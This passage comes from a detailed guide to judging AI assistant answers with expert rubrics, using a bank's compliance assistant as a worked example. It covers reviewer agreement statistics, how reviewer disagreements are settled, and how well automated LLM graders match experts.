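For example, the same study's automated grader gave scores that correlated moderately with the experts' but were consistently too high. The human graders may have agreed closely, since a finance analyst guided them and checked their scorecards, but the correlation alone can't confirm this. Total scores can also match when the individual marks differ. Two reviewers would give an answer the same score if each failed it on a different criterion of equal weight.

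Pooling ratings of better and worse systems can make the intraclass correlation misleadingly high. Kapoor and colleagues had the three radiologists rate 20 answers each from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. The single-reviewer intraclass correlation for accuracy was 0.976, which they label "excellent". But all 60 ratings of ChatGPT's answers were fives, and the other two systems' answers got all fours except for one three. The high correlation therefore reflects little more than the radiologists' agreement that ChatGPT was better.

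The published counts show that the intraclass correlation depends heavily on pooling answers from different systems. It would be zero for Gemini's answers alone. It could not be calculated for ChatGPT's or Copilot's answers alone, because every rating within each set was the same. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their figures do not show that the radiologists could reliably tell better answers from worse ones by the same system.

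The bank could make this mistake by pooling answers from last year's weak assistant with answers from the new one. Its reviewers would appear to agree closely even if they couldn't tell which of the new answers were unsafe. The wisdom-tooth study avoided this by calculating the intraclass correlation separately for each of its four systems.

### Verbal labels and cut-offs

Many researchers describe kappa values with labels that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977. They called 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary.

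Labels for kappa differ between fields. Borgohain and Mariathas cite field trials of the American psychiatric manual DSM-5 that used "very good" for a kappa between 0.60 and 0.79 and "questionable" for the 0.28 for major depression, which is "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale. Labels for the intraclass correlation vary too. Bedi and colleagues describe 0.47 as "good agreement", while Kapoor and colleagues call 0.696 "moderate".

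The same marks can get very different labels on Landis and Koch's scale, depending on the statistic used. Agreement in the two officers' first set of marks is "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

A bank might still want a minimum, such as a kappa of 0.60, before it trusts a rubric. But kappa depends on how common failures are, so the bank could reach 0.60 by adding obviously bad answers to the sample. A pooled figure can also hide a weak criterion. Reviewers will nearly always agree on whether an answer cites 31 CFR 1020.320, and that agreement could keep the pooled figure high even if they often disagree about the 60-day limit.

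Small samples make a cut-off even less useful. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), a study of AI-written clinical summaries, reports a kappa of 0.67 for a single physician, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.83. That range extends from "moderate" to "almost perfect" agreement. For the two officers' kappa of 0.31, the interval is about 0.05 to 0.58.

The most important objection is that reviewers can agree and be wrong. After the radiologists had scored the answers, Kapoor and colleagues compared the answers with current guidance, which advises against routinely shielding dental patients with lead aprons or thyroid collars. They found outdated or unqualified advice on shielding in 12 of Gemini's 20 answers and 11 of Copilot's. One Copilot answer said that aprons and collars are "always used", and all three radiologists gave it four out of five for both accuracy and safety. The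 later check was not a blind review by independent experts, but the conflict with the guidance is clear.

Cornelisse and colleagues do not set a minimum for OMNI, and say it is meant to structure and document expert judgement. That seems right, because reviewers can agree closely on a flawed criterion, although low agreement is still a good reason to investigate one.

### What to report

For each critical yes-or-no criterion, the bank should publish the four counts, because a reader can calculate every other figure from them. It should also publish percentage agreement, kappa and AC1, with confidence intervals for the two coefficients. A large gap between kappa and AC1 usually means one mark is much more common than the other, and the reader should look at the failures.

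For ratings and scores, the bank should name the exact statistic, including the weights or the form of the intraclass correlation. It should also give each reviewer's average, which would show any difference in strictness. It should count "not applicable" ratings separately and break down the results by version of the assistant.

When more than two people grade, a single agreement score for the group can hide one unreliable reviewer. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 written cases into three levels of risk. Their agreement as a group, measured by AC2, was 0.44, but individual clinicians' agreement with the reference answers, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. They were classifying patients rather than grading AI answers, but compliance officers could easily differ as much.

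Confidence intervals should account for the relationship between marks on the same answer. Software can do this by repeatedly drawing whole answers, with all their marks, at random from the sample and recalculating the coefficient each time. The report should also include the number of answers and reviewers, and whether the reviewers marked independently, because marks changed after a discussion don't measure independent agreement.

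Finally, the bank can mix in some answers that an expert has already found to break the rule, without telling the reviewers which ones. The share they catch is direct evidence of how often they miss failures, which agreement coefficients don't measure.

For C2, the report could read:

Two compliance officers independently marked 100 answers from one version of the assistant. Both marked 80 as met and 5 as not met. They disagreed on the other 15, with one officer marking 8 of them as met and the other marking the remaining 7 as met. Agreement was 85%, kappa was 0.31 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.58) and AC1 was 0.81. Of the 20 answers that at least one officer failed, both failed 5.

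## Why reviewers disagree and how their marks are settled

The bank's two compliance officers disagreed about C2, the criterion for the 60-day limit, on 15 of 100 answers. Before the bank settles those marks, it should find out why they differ. One officer may have overlooked something or may be stricter than the other. The criterion may be unclear, or the question may leave out a fact that each officer filled in differently.

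### What HealthBench shows about the causes

Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the causes of disagreement in HealthBench's 60,896 marks. Each case in their analysis is one criterion applied to one answer, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

The researchers first measured how much of the variation in marks depended on who was marking and how much on the criterion.

| Source of variation | Share | What it includes |
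|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are stricter than others |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Some criteria are harder to meet than others |
| Residual | 81.8% | Everything else |

Differences in strictness between physicians had little effect on how often they disagreed. When the researchers removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual marking patterns, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion being marked had a larger effect on whether an answer passed, but it explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians agreed.

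Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the residual as physicians reacting differently to the same case or marking inconsistently, but it also includes real differences between good and bad answers, because their model has no term for the answer itself. The disagreement rate gives a rough estimate of the split. For yes-or-no marks, the variance within a case is half the rate at which pairs of physicians disagree, or about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. Disagreement therefore accounts for about 60 of the residual's 81.8 percentage points, and differences between answers account for the other 20 or so.

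Missing information had a clearer effect. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained, and these labels covered 8,526 cases.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Only the medicine itself | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Neither | 2,730 | 13.2% |

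Physicians disagreed roughly twice as often when the conversation left something out, but no more often than usual when medicine had no settled answer. One possible reason for the second result is that reviewers can fairly easily check a criterion about whether an answer admits uncertainty. Cases about hedging had the lowest disagreement rate of the seven themes, 19.2%, while those about asking for more context had the highest, 30.0%.

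The type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. About 94% of the cases had exactly two graders, so most disagreements had no majority to show which mark was unusual. No physician marked the same case twice, so the data can't show how often physicians would have disagreed with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reread breast biopsies and, for one borderline diagnosis, repeated their own earlier reading only 53% of the time.

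Reviewers seem to disagree most often on borderline answers, but this finding is partly circular because the study used the same marks to measure both disagreement and answer quality. Zheng and colleagues describe borderline answers in ClinConsensus as broadly plausible but not explicit about important details.

### Experts with different standards

Reviewers' strictness mattered much more in a study of mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages from people with psychiatric symptoms. They used eight five-point scales and had trained together for 90 minutes. Even so, the intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the scales. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts than about those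 on attention deficit disorder.

Reviewers agreed least on whether a response made the AI's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a two, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a four. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said that a response needed to remind users explicitly that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. The colleague thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

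A more specific criterion would probably have removed this disagreement from the marks, because two psychiatrists can easily agree on whether a response contains an explicit reminder. They might still disagree about whether it should contain one, but they could have that argument once, while writing the rubric, and everyone would know what the marks meant.

Reviewers may agree more when their rubrics are more detailed. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers who used detailed lists of legal issues agreed with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87. In the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), 15 mental health clinicians rated how chatbots handled suicide risk on five broad dimensions, and their ratings matched only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the dimension. The tasks also differ in many other ways, so the rubrics may explain only part of the gap.

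### Preventing avoidable disagreement

The HealthBench results suggest addressing missing facts first. A psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study said that raters have to picture the patient, and "I might imagine a different person than you do." A question about a suspicious activity report (SAR) can specify what kind of institution is asking, when the institution detected the facts and whether it has a suspect.

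The assistant must receive the same facts as the reviewers, or they may fail it for ignoring a fact it was never given. If real users often leave a fact out, the bank should keep the question unchanged and add a criterion for how the answer should handle the missing fact. Reviewers also need the same version of the regulation.

Matching reviewers to their own field may not make them agree more, and accuracy is a better reason to do it. Borgohain and Mariathas found no increase in agreement, but their test was weak because they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had marked.

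Blinding keeps reviewers from favouring a particular system or copying one another. In *Assessing the reliability of AI-generated responses to patient-oriented lung cancer questions*, Özer and Gedikoğlu Pirim (2026) asked two thoracic surgeons to rate answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini independently. The researchers hid the systems' names and shuffled the answers, but each system's distinctive formatting could still reveal which one wrote an answer. A bank comparing two versions of its assistant could reduce this risk by converting all the answers to plain text, unless the rubric covers formatting.

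If the bank later wants to use the reviewers' marks to test an automated grader, the reviewers shouldn't see that grader's marks either. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of hip fractures* kept its expert panel from seeing the software's output for this reason.

Before the real grading, reviewers can practise on a small set of answers that includes some borderline ones. They mark these alone, compare their marks, discuss the differences and clarify the criteria. They should then mark a fresh set, because agreement on answers they have already discussed is weak evidence that they will agree on new ones.

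The discussions are worth saving for new reviewers. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020), ten eye-care professionals who weren't specialists received feedback on images they had labelled wrongly. Those who also saw experts' discussions of the images understood the reasons for the correct diagnosis better than those who saw only their mistakes.

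Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would have helped their psychiatrists, and warn that long discussions can make people conform instead of judging independently. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that reviewers' strictness can also drift over time. The bank can check for drift by slipping a few old answers into each month's batch. This would also show how often officers contradict their own earlier marks, which HealthBench's data can't show.

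### Ways to settle a split

Researchers settle disagreements between reviewers in many ways. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* looked at 167 datasets for testing software that reads eye images. Some teams discussed their disagreements or took a majority vote, some repeated the review until everyone agreed, and others asked a senior clinician to decide.

**A third expert** is often the simplest way to settle a disagreement. Li, Lin and Lv (2026), in *Performance evaluation of mainstream large language models in autoimmune hepatitis patient education*, had two clinicians rate 100 AI answers and called in a third when their scores differed. In the bank's case, the third expert would mark 15 answers, adding 7.5% to the existing 200 marks. *LexRubric* paid its legal experts about $1.50 per answer. At that price, the first two rounds of marking would cost $300 and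 the third expert $22.50. A senior US compliance lawyer would probably charge far more.

The third expert should mark the answer before seeing the other marks, so that they don't just side with the more senior colleague. One person's opinion still decides every split, so the bank might rotate the job. The bigger problem is that nobody rechecks an answer that the first two reviewers both passed by mistake, so the bank should also send the third expert a random sample of the answers those two agreed on.

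**A majority vote of three** gives the same result as an independent third expert, because a third mark can't overturn two that match. If all three experts mark everything, the bank pays for 300 marks instead of 215. The extra marks are useful mainly for measuring the reviewers.

A majority can also outvote the one person who noticed the error. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), three retina specialists graded photographs for diabetic eye disease. Their majority vote missed 11.9% of the moderate or worse cases that they identified after discussion. The study treated the grades reached by discussion as correct, so it couldn't show how often those grades were wrong.

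**Discussion to consensus** takes longer and can go wrong socially. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, first brought three sleep technologists together in a room. They joked about one another's grading style, and the most dominant or apparently most expert members swayed the others. A video call had similar problems. The researchers then moved the discussion online, with these steps:

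1. Three experts mark every case alone.
2. One expert reviews the disputed cases, seeing the others' marks but not their names.
3. The expert chooses a mark, cites at least one rule from the guideline, and says how far the evidence meets each part of it.
4. The next expert reads those reasons and does the same.
5. A case closes when all three agree. The process ends after each expert has had one turn.

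In the main study, 36 technologists classified 10,349 short segments of sleep recordings. They disagreed on 4,543, and 1,667 of those (37%) were still unresolved at the end. The researchers paid each technologist $112.50 for an estimated three hours of work, covering the initial marking and one review.

The bank would need a rule for cases where reviewers still disagree. In *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), two retina specialists took turns revising their grades, up to three times each, and a senior specialist decided any cases they hadn't resolved.

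The best method depends on why the reviewers disagree. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (2021), Duggan, Reicher and colleagues had two separate panels of three radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays, then used Krippendorff's alpha to compare the panels' verdicts under different rules.

| Finding | Main cause of disagreement | Single radiologist | Majority vote | Any one radiologist reports it | After discussion |
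|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | Some overlooked it | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Fluid in the lungs | They drew the line in different places | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Cloudy area | They classified it differently | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |

When one radiologist spotted a fracture, the others almost always accepted it once they knew about it. Discussion was most useful for fluid in the lungs, where the radiologists had to agree on how much was enough to report. Discussion settled 88% of disagreements within two rounds, but the agreed answer wasn't necessarily correct. On one X-ray of a possible collapsed lung, the two panels reached opposite conclusions after discussing the image.

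Escalating an answer when even one reviewer flags danger suits critical criteria, because a wrong deadline in a well-written answer is as easy to overlook as a fracture. Suppose each reviewer independently misses 30% of unsafe answers and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones.

| Rule | Unsafe answers passed | Safe answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 30% | 5% |
| Majority of three | 22% | 0.7% |
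| Either of two flags it | 9% | 10% |
| Any of three flags it | 3% | 14% |

Real officers would miss more unsafe answers than this because their mistakes are not fully independent. If one answer in 100 is unsafe, two officers would flag about 11 safe answers for every unsafe one, which is a reason to send flagged answers to a senior expert instead of failing them automatically. But a senior expert who mostly sees false alarms may start approving answers without reading them closely.

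**Averaging within a tolerance** works only for rating scales. Özer and Gedikoğlu Pirim's surgeons discussed an answer only if their ratings differed by more than one point out of four. This saves time, but on their accuracy scale a two means errors affect how a reader would interpret the answer, while a three means they don't. The surgeons could therefore disagree about whether an error mattered and never discuss it. The study kept both ratings in its analysis. A bank that averages ratings when they differ slightly should make an exception when they fall on opposite sides of the pass mark.

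**Keeping every reviewer's mark** avoids forcing a single verdict when reviewers disagree. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the urgency of medical cases, uses physicians' agreement to separate clear cases from ambiguous ones. It scores models on whether they give the right answer in clear cases and on how well they reflect the physicians' uncertainty in ambiguous ones.

Measuring that uncertainty well takes many marks. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained language models on judgements about pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. About ten labels per pair gave most of the improvement in matching the overall spread of opinion, but learning which pairs people disagreed about took 20 to 50. The numbers may differ for experts grading professional answers, but 20 marks at $1.50 each would cost $30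 per answer. With two officers, the bank can record that they split, but it can't tell whether the profession is evenly divided or one officer has an unusual opinion, and it still needs a yes or no for its gate.

### Statistical models of reviewers

Some methods estimate how reliable or strict each reviewer is and take this into account when settling marks. The Dawid-Skene model, which two statisticians proposed in 1979 for patients' medical records, estimates reliability without an answer key. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of videos labelled for how engaged the viewer looks, describes the procedure:

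1. Estimate the correct mark for each item from everyone's marks, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each reviewer with those estimates to find their error rates.
3. Estimate the correct marks again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

Suppose 10% of answers break the rule. A careful officer catches 90% of them and wrongly fails 5% of the good answers, while a less careful officer catches 60% and wrongly fails 20%. An answer that only the careful officer fails has a 50% chance of breaking the rule, compared with about 3% for an answer that only the less careful officer fails. A simple count would treat both cases as a tie.

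In a simulation with three, five or seven votes per item, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that Dawid-Skene was six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority voting. The gain fell to about three points when none of the simulated labellers was deliberately unhelpful. The simulation favoured the model because the labellers made their mistakes independently, as Dawid-Skene assumes they do (*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, 2019). If the same phrase misleads every officer, the model will treat their shared mistake as the truth.

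The marks from the bank's two officers don't provide enough information to fit this model, which has five unknowns: the share of bad answers and two error rates for each officer. The four counts in their table provide only three independent facts, because they must add up to 100. If a third officer marked every answer, there would be seven facts for seven unknowns, which is just enough in theory. But if only a dozen answers break the rule, the estimates of how often each officer misses one would still be very rough.

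Dawid-Skene also assumes that every item has one correct mark. Kohli applied it to a dataset in which more than 100 people had judged whether conversations with a chatbot were safe. Many of them had disagreed, but the model treated their differences of opinion as mistakes and gave its verdict a probability above 99% on 98% of the conversations.

The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, adjusts for strictness. For a yes-or-no criterion, it can take this form:

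*log(chance of "met" ÷ chance of "not met") = answer quality − criterion difficulty − reviewer strictness*

If an average reviewer has an 80% chance of passing an answer, a reviewer who is one unit stricter has about a 60% chance. The model estimates all three quantities together, so being assigned a strict reviewer doesn't lower an answer's final score.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied the model to 15 people's ratings of news summaries written by different AI systems and, for comparison, by humans. After the adjustment, two systems trained on human feedback moved ahead of the system that had led on raw averages, partly because harsh raters had marked one of the two. The researchers call this a proof of concept. They had no independent measure of the summaries' quality, so the new order may not be correct.

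The model works only if reviewers grade some of the same answers. If one officer grades every answer from the old version of the assistant and another grades every answer from the new one, there is no way to tell whether lower marks come from a stricter officer or a worse assistant. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend roughly three to five ratings per answer, with enough shared answers to link the reviewers' marks.

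Correcting for reviewers' strictness would have changed little in HealthBench, where physician identity explained 2.4% of the variation. It would have changed the psychiatrists' ratings more, but would have treated one psychiatrist's considered view on disclaimers as a tendency to mark low. With only two officers, the bank would do better to read the 15 disputed answers than to correct for strictness.

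### Error or information?

Experts differ on whether disagreement is a fault to remove. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein treat it as one in their book *Noise* (2021). As Borgohain and Mariathas explain, the book distinguishes level noise, a person's general strictness, from pattern noise, how that person reacts to particular cases. Occasion noise is the variation in one person's judgement from one time to another. In this view, whether an answer about a filing deadline passes shouldn't depend on which officer reads it.

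In a 2015 article, the data-labeling researchers Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty challenged the idea that every item has a single true label. They traced disagreement to ambiguous material, incomplete instructions and differences between people. The computational linguist Barbara Plank argued in 2022 that variation in people's labels is more than noise and that researchers should account for it when they build and test models. On this view, a majority vote can discard evidence that a question or criterion is unclear.

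Jafari and colleagues argue that adjudication could not have settled their psychiatrists' differences, because it would have required someone to give up a reasonable clinical philosophy, and that averaging would have produced a standard none of them held. They suggest that experts state their approach before they start, and that researchers record that approach with each rating.

The interviews are good evidence that an expert can be consistent and still differ from colleagues. But the study had only three psychiatrists, and an expert can apply a bad standard consistently. The HealthBench results are a problem for both sides. If legitimate medical differences caused most disagreement, physicians should have disagreed more often where medicine was uncertain, but they didn't. Missing information, which a better question could supply, also explained very little of the disagreement.

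It makes sense for the bank to check whether an authoritative source settles the point. The regulation settles C2, so if officers disagree on C2, either a mark is wrong or the criterion is unclear. C5, on recording the detection date, rests on the expert's judgement, so officers can reasonably disagree about it. The bank should record its choice on C5 as its own policy.

### Settling a split on the SAR question

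Suppose a new version of the assistant cites the regulation and says that a bank with no suspect has "normally 30 days, longer in some cases", counting from initial detection. C2 reads: "The answer says that a bank with no identified suspect may extend the deadline, to at most 60 calendar days from initial detection."

Maria marks C2 as met and Tom marks it as not met. They agree that the answer meets C1 and C3 and no other criterion. With Maria's mark, the answer scores 23 out of 30, or 0.77, and passes the gate. With Tom's, it scores 0.50 and has a critical failure. The bank handles the split as follows:

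1. Software notices the split on a critical criterion and holds the answer.
2. Maria and Tom each write a short reason without seeing the other's. Maria writes that the answer tells the officer an extension exists. Tom writes that it gives no limit.
3. A senior compliance lawyer marks the answer from the regulation, without seeing their marks or the automated grader's, and only then reads their reasons.
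4. The lawyer decides on "not met", because an officer who relied on "longer in some cases" could file on day 75.
5. The lawyer records the cause as an unclear criterion. Maria had read the extension as the main point of C2 and the 60 days as a detail.

The expert who wrote the rubric then rewrites C2:

> The answer gives 60 calendar days from initial detection as the filing deadline for a bank with no identified suspect. An equivalent such as "30 days, plus up to 30 more" also counts. The criterion is not met if the answer mentions an extension without this limit or counts the 60 days from any other date.

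The weight and critical status stay the same. Maria and Tom try the new wording on a few answers they haven't discussed, including "30 days plus a further 60", before using it for real grading.

The bank must also regrade earlier answers on the rewritten C2. Suppose 36 of the previous version's 40 answers about this deadline met the old C2, but only 31 meet the rewritten one when the officers regrade them. If 34 of the new version's 40 answers meet the rewritten C2, the new version is better, although comparing its 34 with the original 36 would make it look worse.

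The officers need to regrade all 40 old answers on C2, including those they agreed on, because both may have accepted a vague extension. They should do this without seeing the original marks. Only C2 has changed, so they can keep their marks on the other criteria.

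## When software can grade in place of experts

Maria and Tom had to regrade 40 old answers because the wording of one criterion changed, and the bank will need new grades for every new version of its assistant. An automated grader costs far less for this work. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, paid clinicians in Rwanda about $9.17 to rate each answer, while the most expensive of their five automated graders cost about 12 cents. At those prices, grading the 460 answers in the bank's release test would cost about $4,200 with experts and about $54 with software.

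### How an automated grader works

For each mark, the grader usually receives its instructions, the question, the answer and one criterion, and it returns "met" or "not met" with a short reason. On the SAR question, this might look as follows:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | How soon must the bank file a SAR when it has not identified a suspect? |
| Answer | The bank has 30 calendar days from initial detection and, because there is no suspect, a further 60 days to identify one. |
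| Criterion (C2) | The answer gives 60 calendar days from initial detection as the filing deadline for a bank with no identified suspect. |
| Mark | Not met |
| Reason | The answer adds 60 days to the first 30, which allows 90 days in total. |

Ordinary software then adds up the weights and applies the gate, as it does with reviewers' marks. The graders in PRBench and *LexRubric* mark one criterion at a time, and a formula calculates the total.

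Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) did not show the grader the question in *ProfBench*, a benchmark of professional reports, because their criteria were self-contained and they thought the question might confuse the grader. That would work for C2, but not for a criterion on whether the answer applies the rule for the user's type of business.

The grader's explanation helps a reviewer check the mark, but it can be wrong too. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of such graders, found reports of them misdescribing answers and inventing flaws. The bank can have the grader quote the passage behind each mark and use software to check that the answer contains those words. This doesn't help when the mark is based on something missing from the answer.

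### Checking the grader against experts

The bank should test the grader on expert marks that nobody used to write or adjust its instructions:

1. Experts mark a sample of answers independently, without seeing the grader's marks.
2. The bank divides the sample by question, so that all answers to one question fall in the same part.
3. Developers use one part to improve the grader's instructions.
4. They stop making changes and run the grader on the other part.
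5. The bank compares the grader with each expert, and the experts with each other.

If developers see the results of step 4 and then revise the instructions, they need new expert marks for the next test.

For PanCanBench, Zhao and colleagues set aside 40 questions with 424 criteria for this purpose. Akyürek and colleagues used the same marks to choose PRBench's grader from three candidates and to measure its agreement with experts. This can make the chosen grader look better than it is, but the effect was probably small, because the two best candidates were almost equal and they chose the cheaper one.

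### How closely graders match experts

In several tests, automated graders agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

| Benchmark | Grader | Statistic | Grader and experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench | Three models, tested separately | Kappa | 0.535 to 0.605 | 0.589 |
| PanCanBench | GPT-5 | Kappa | 0.528 | 0.518 |
| LexRubric | Qwen3.6-27B | Kappa | 0.589 | – |
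| MedHELM | Panel of three models | Intraclass correlation | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| FrontierFinance | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Pearson correlation | 0.627 | 0.986 |

In PRBench, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than the second expert on kappa but slightly lower on macro F1, which gives the "met" and "not met" categories equal weight. The same happened in PanCanBench, where the two experts were oncology fellows. By these measures, the graders were roughly as good as another expert.

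For LexRubric, three legal experts marked six models' answers to 50 questions. The software grader gave the same mark as an expert 79.36% of the time, on average, and put pairs of models in the same order as the experts 90% of the time. When the researchers ranked all 18 models with other software graders, pairs kept the same order at least 98% of the time. The software graders' rankings matched each other more closely than they matched the experts', so adding a second software grader may not expose the first one's mistakes.

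MedHELM averaged the panel's ratings and removed differences in strictness from the scores, so its result can't show whether the panel was more lenient than the clinicians.

FrontierFinance found that software agreed more closely with experts when it used their detailed rubric. Krumdick and colleagues first gave the software brief instructions, written by someone without financial expertise, and asked for a single score from 0 to 100. Those scores had a correlation of 0.204 with the experts' grades. The correlation rose to 0.627 when the software applied the experts' rubric one category at a time. Some of the improvement may have come from grading in smaller steps, and the experts had graded only ten tasks.

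### Contrary evidence from Rwanda

Williams and colleagues got much worse results. They collected answers to 524 questions asked by Rwandan community health workers, some by AI models and some by local clinicians. Six other clinicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 general criteria and discussed any large differences. Five automated graders then rated the same answers.

The best grader, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on four of the 11 criteria. MedGemma matched them on three, GPT-5 on two, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-OSS on none. Gemini was too lenient on eight criteria and GPT-5 too harsh on eight. A match required 95% certainty that the grader's expected score was within 0.2 points of the clinicians', so some of the failures could be small differences or inconclusive results.

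Combining the graders helped a little. The best panel matched the clinicians on five criteria, but the researchers had chosen its weights to fit the same clinicians' scores. A panel that weighted all five graders equally matched the clinicians on only one criterion.

The graders failed most seriously on potential demographic bias, giving almost every answer a perfect score although the clinicians had found problems in some. The graders' instructions included the full rubric and four examples of human scores. Williams and colleagues suggest that the clinicians' knowledge of local practice explains part of the gap, and that adding detailed Rwandan guidelines to the instructions might reduce it.

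They also contrast their results with HealthBench, whose researchers reported that GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria they compared. They suggest one reason for the difference is that HealthBench's criteria are specific to each case and need only a yes or no. This is probably only partly right, because those 34 criteria were general. The yes-or-no format and the local setting may matter more.

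The graders' performance also depended on the language and length of the answers. GPT-5 became harsher and MedGemma more lenient when grading answers in Kinyarwanda. Gemini strongly favoured longer answers despite instructions not to, while GPT-5 favoured them no more than the clinicians did.

All these graders date from 2025, and newer models may do better. But a bank can't assume that a newer grader lacks these weaknesses until it has tested for them.

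### Rare errors behind good averages

A grader can match experts on almost every mark and still miss the errors that matter most. Suppose the bank compares 1,800 marks, six for each of 300 answers. The experts mark 1,200 as met and 600 as not met, and ten of the failures are on C2, for unlawful deadlines. The grader gives the same marks except that it passes nine of those ten answers. Agreement is 99.5% and kappa is 0.99, but the grader has missed 90% of the unlawful deadlines.

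*SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether models give in to pressure in simulated emergency care. Two physicians and a panel of three graders labelled 95 conversations. On the main question of whether the model had given in, the panel's kappa with each physician was above 0.93. But one physician labelled five conversations as "avoidance" and the other labelled ten, while the panel labelled none that way.

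A sample may also contain no errors to catch. In *MedCaseAgent* (2026), a study of AI-written case reports, the grader and the clinicians both found no invented facts in any of the 30 reports. Their perfect agreement doesn't show whether the grader would notice an invented fact.

Graders can be too lenient or too strict on safety. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four graders were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians. GPT-5.5 alone passed 17 of 50 answers that this clinician had failed. Requiring all four graders to pass an answer roughly halved that number, but so did using the best single grader. The panel of models in *PatientAgentBench* (2026) was stricter, rating clinical safety almost one point lower than clinicians did. Strictness is the safer error, but a bank with a grader this strict would spend much of its experts' time on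 false alarms.

The bank should therefore count how many known failures the grader catches on each critical criterion. Even if the grader catches all 30 failures in a sample, its true miss rate could be as high as 10%, using the same calculation as for the release test's upper limits. If one answer in 100 has a wrong deadline, the bank would need to review about 3,000 answers to find 30 real examples. Experts can write some faulty answers instead, but these may be easier to catch than the assistant's own mistakes, so the bank should save every real failure it finds for future tests.

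### Favouritism towards related models

A model used as a grader may favour its own answers or those of related models. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) warns that this can distort comparisons between models even when the grader's overall agreement with experts looks high.

Wang and colleagues measured it using reports that o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1 had written on physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Experts had marked 7,347 combinations of a report and a criterion, and the researchers tested the graders on half of them. For each model's reports, they calculated:

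*bias = share of criteria the grader marks as met − share the experts mark as met*

The bias index is the highest of the three biases minus the lowest. The table gives some of the results in percentage points.

| Grader | Bias for o3 | Bias for DeepSeek R1 | Bias for Grok 4 | Bias index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +5.5 | +4.6 | +5.0 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.1 | +2.8 | +2.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning | −6.5 | −5.2 | −10.2 | 5.0 |
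| GPT-4.1 nano | −14.5 | −2.1 | −0.7 | 13.8 |

The bias doesn't always favour models from the grader's own developer. GPT-4.1 nano graded o3 much too harshly, although OpenAI made both. Anthropic made none of the three models being graded, but its Claude Sonnet 4 still graded Grok 4 more harshly than the other two. If experts had rated Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1 equally, Claude Sonnet 4's grades would put Grok 4 five points behind.

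More reasoning generally improved graders' agreement with experts but also tended to increase their bias towards o3. Wang and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-120B and adjusted how much it reasoned depending on the subject and type of criterion. This gave a bias index of 0.5 and matched Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall result at less than 2% of the cost.

A grader can have a low bias index and still be inaccurate. GPT-4.1 showed almost no bias between the three models but scored all of them about five points too high. An error of that size could raise the score of a new version of the bank's assistant from 0.71 to 0.76, above the release threshold of 0.75.

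FrontierFinance's software grader gave higher scores than human graders and favored its own model. It gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% on 25 tasks, while human graders gave GPT-5.4 70.9% on the ten they marked. The software also gave its own model's spreadsheets 84.0%, more than it gave those of the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Krumdick and colleagues excluded the grader's own model from one analysis because of this bias.

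The bank should choose a grader from a different family than the model behind its assistant, so that the two are less likely to misread the rule in the same way. If the bank is choosing among models from several companies, it should measure the grader's bias for each model.

### Expert-marked examples in the instructions

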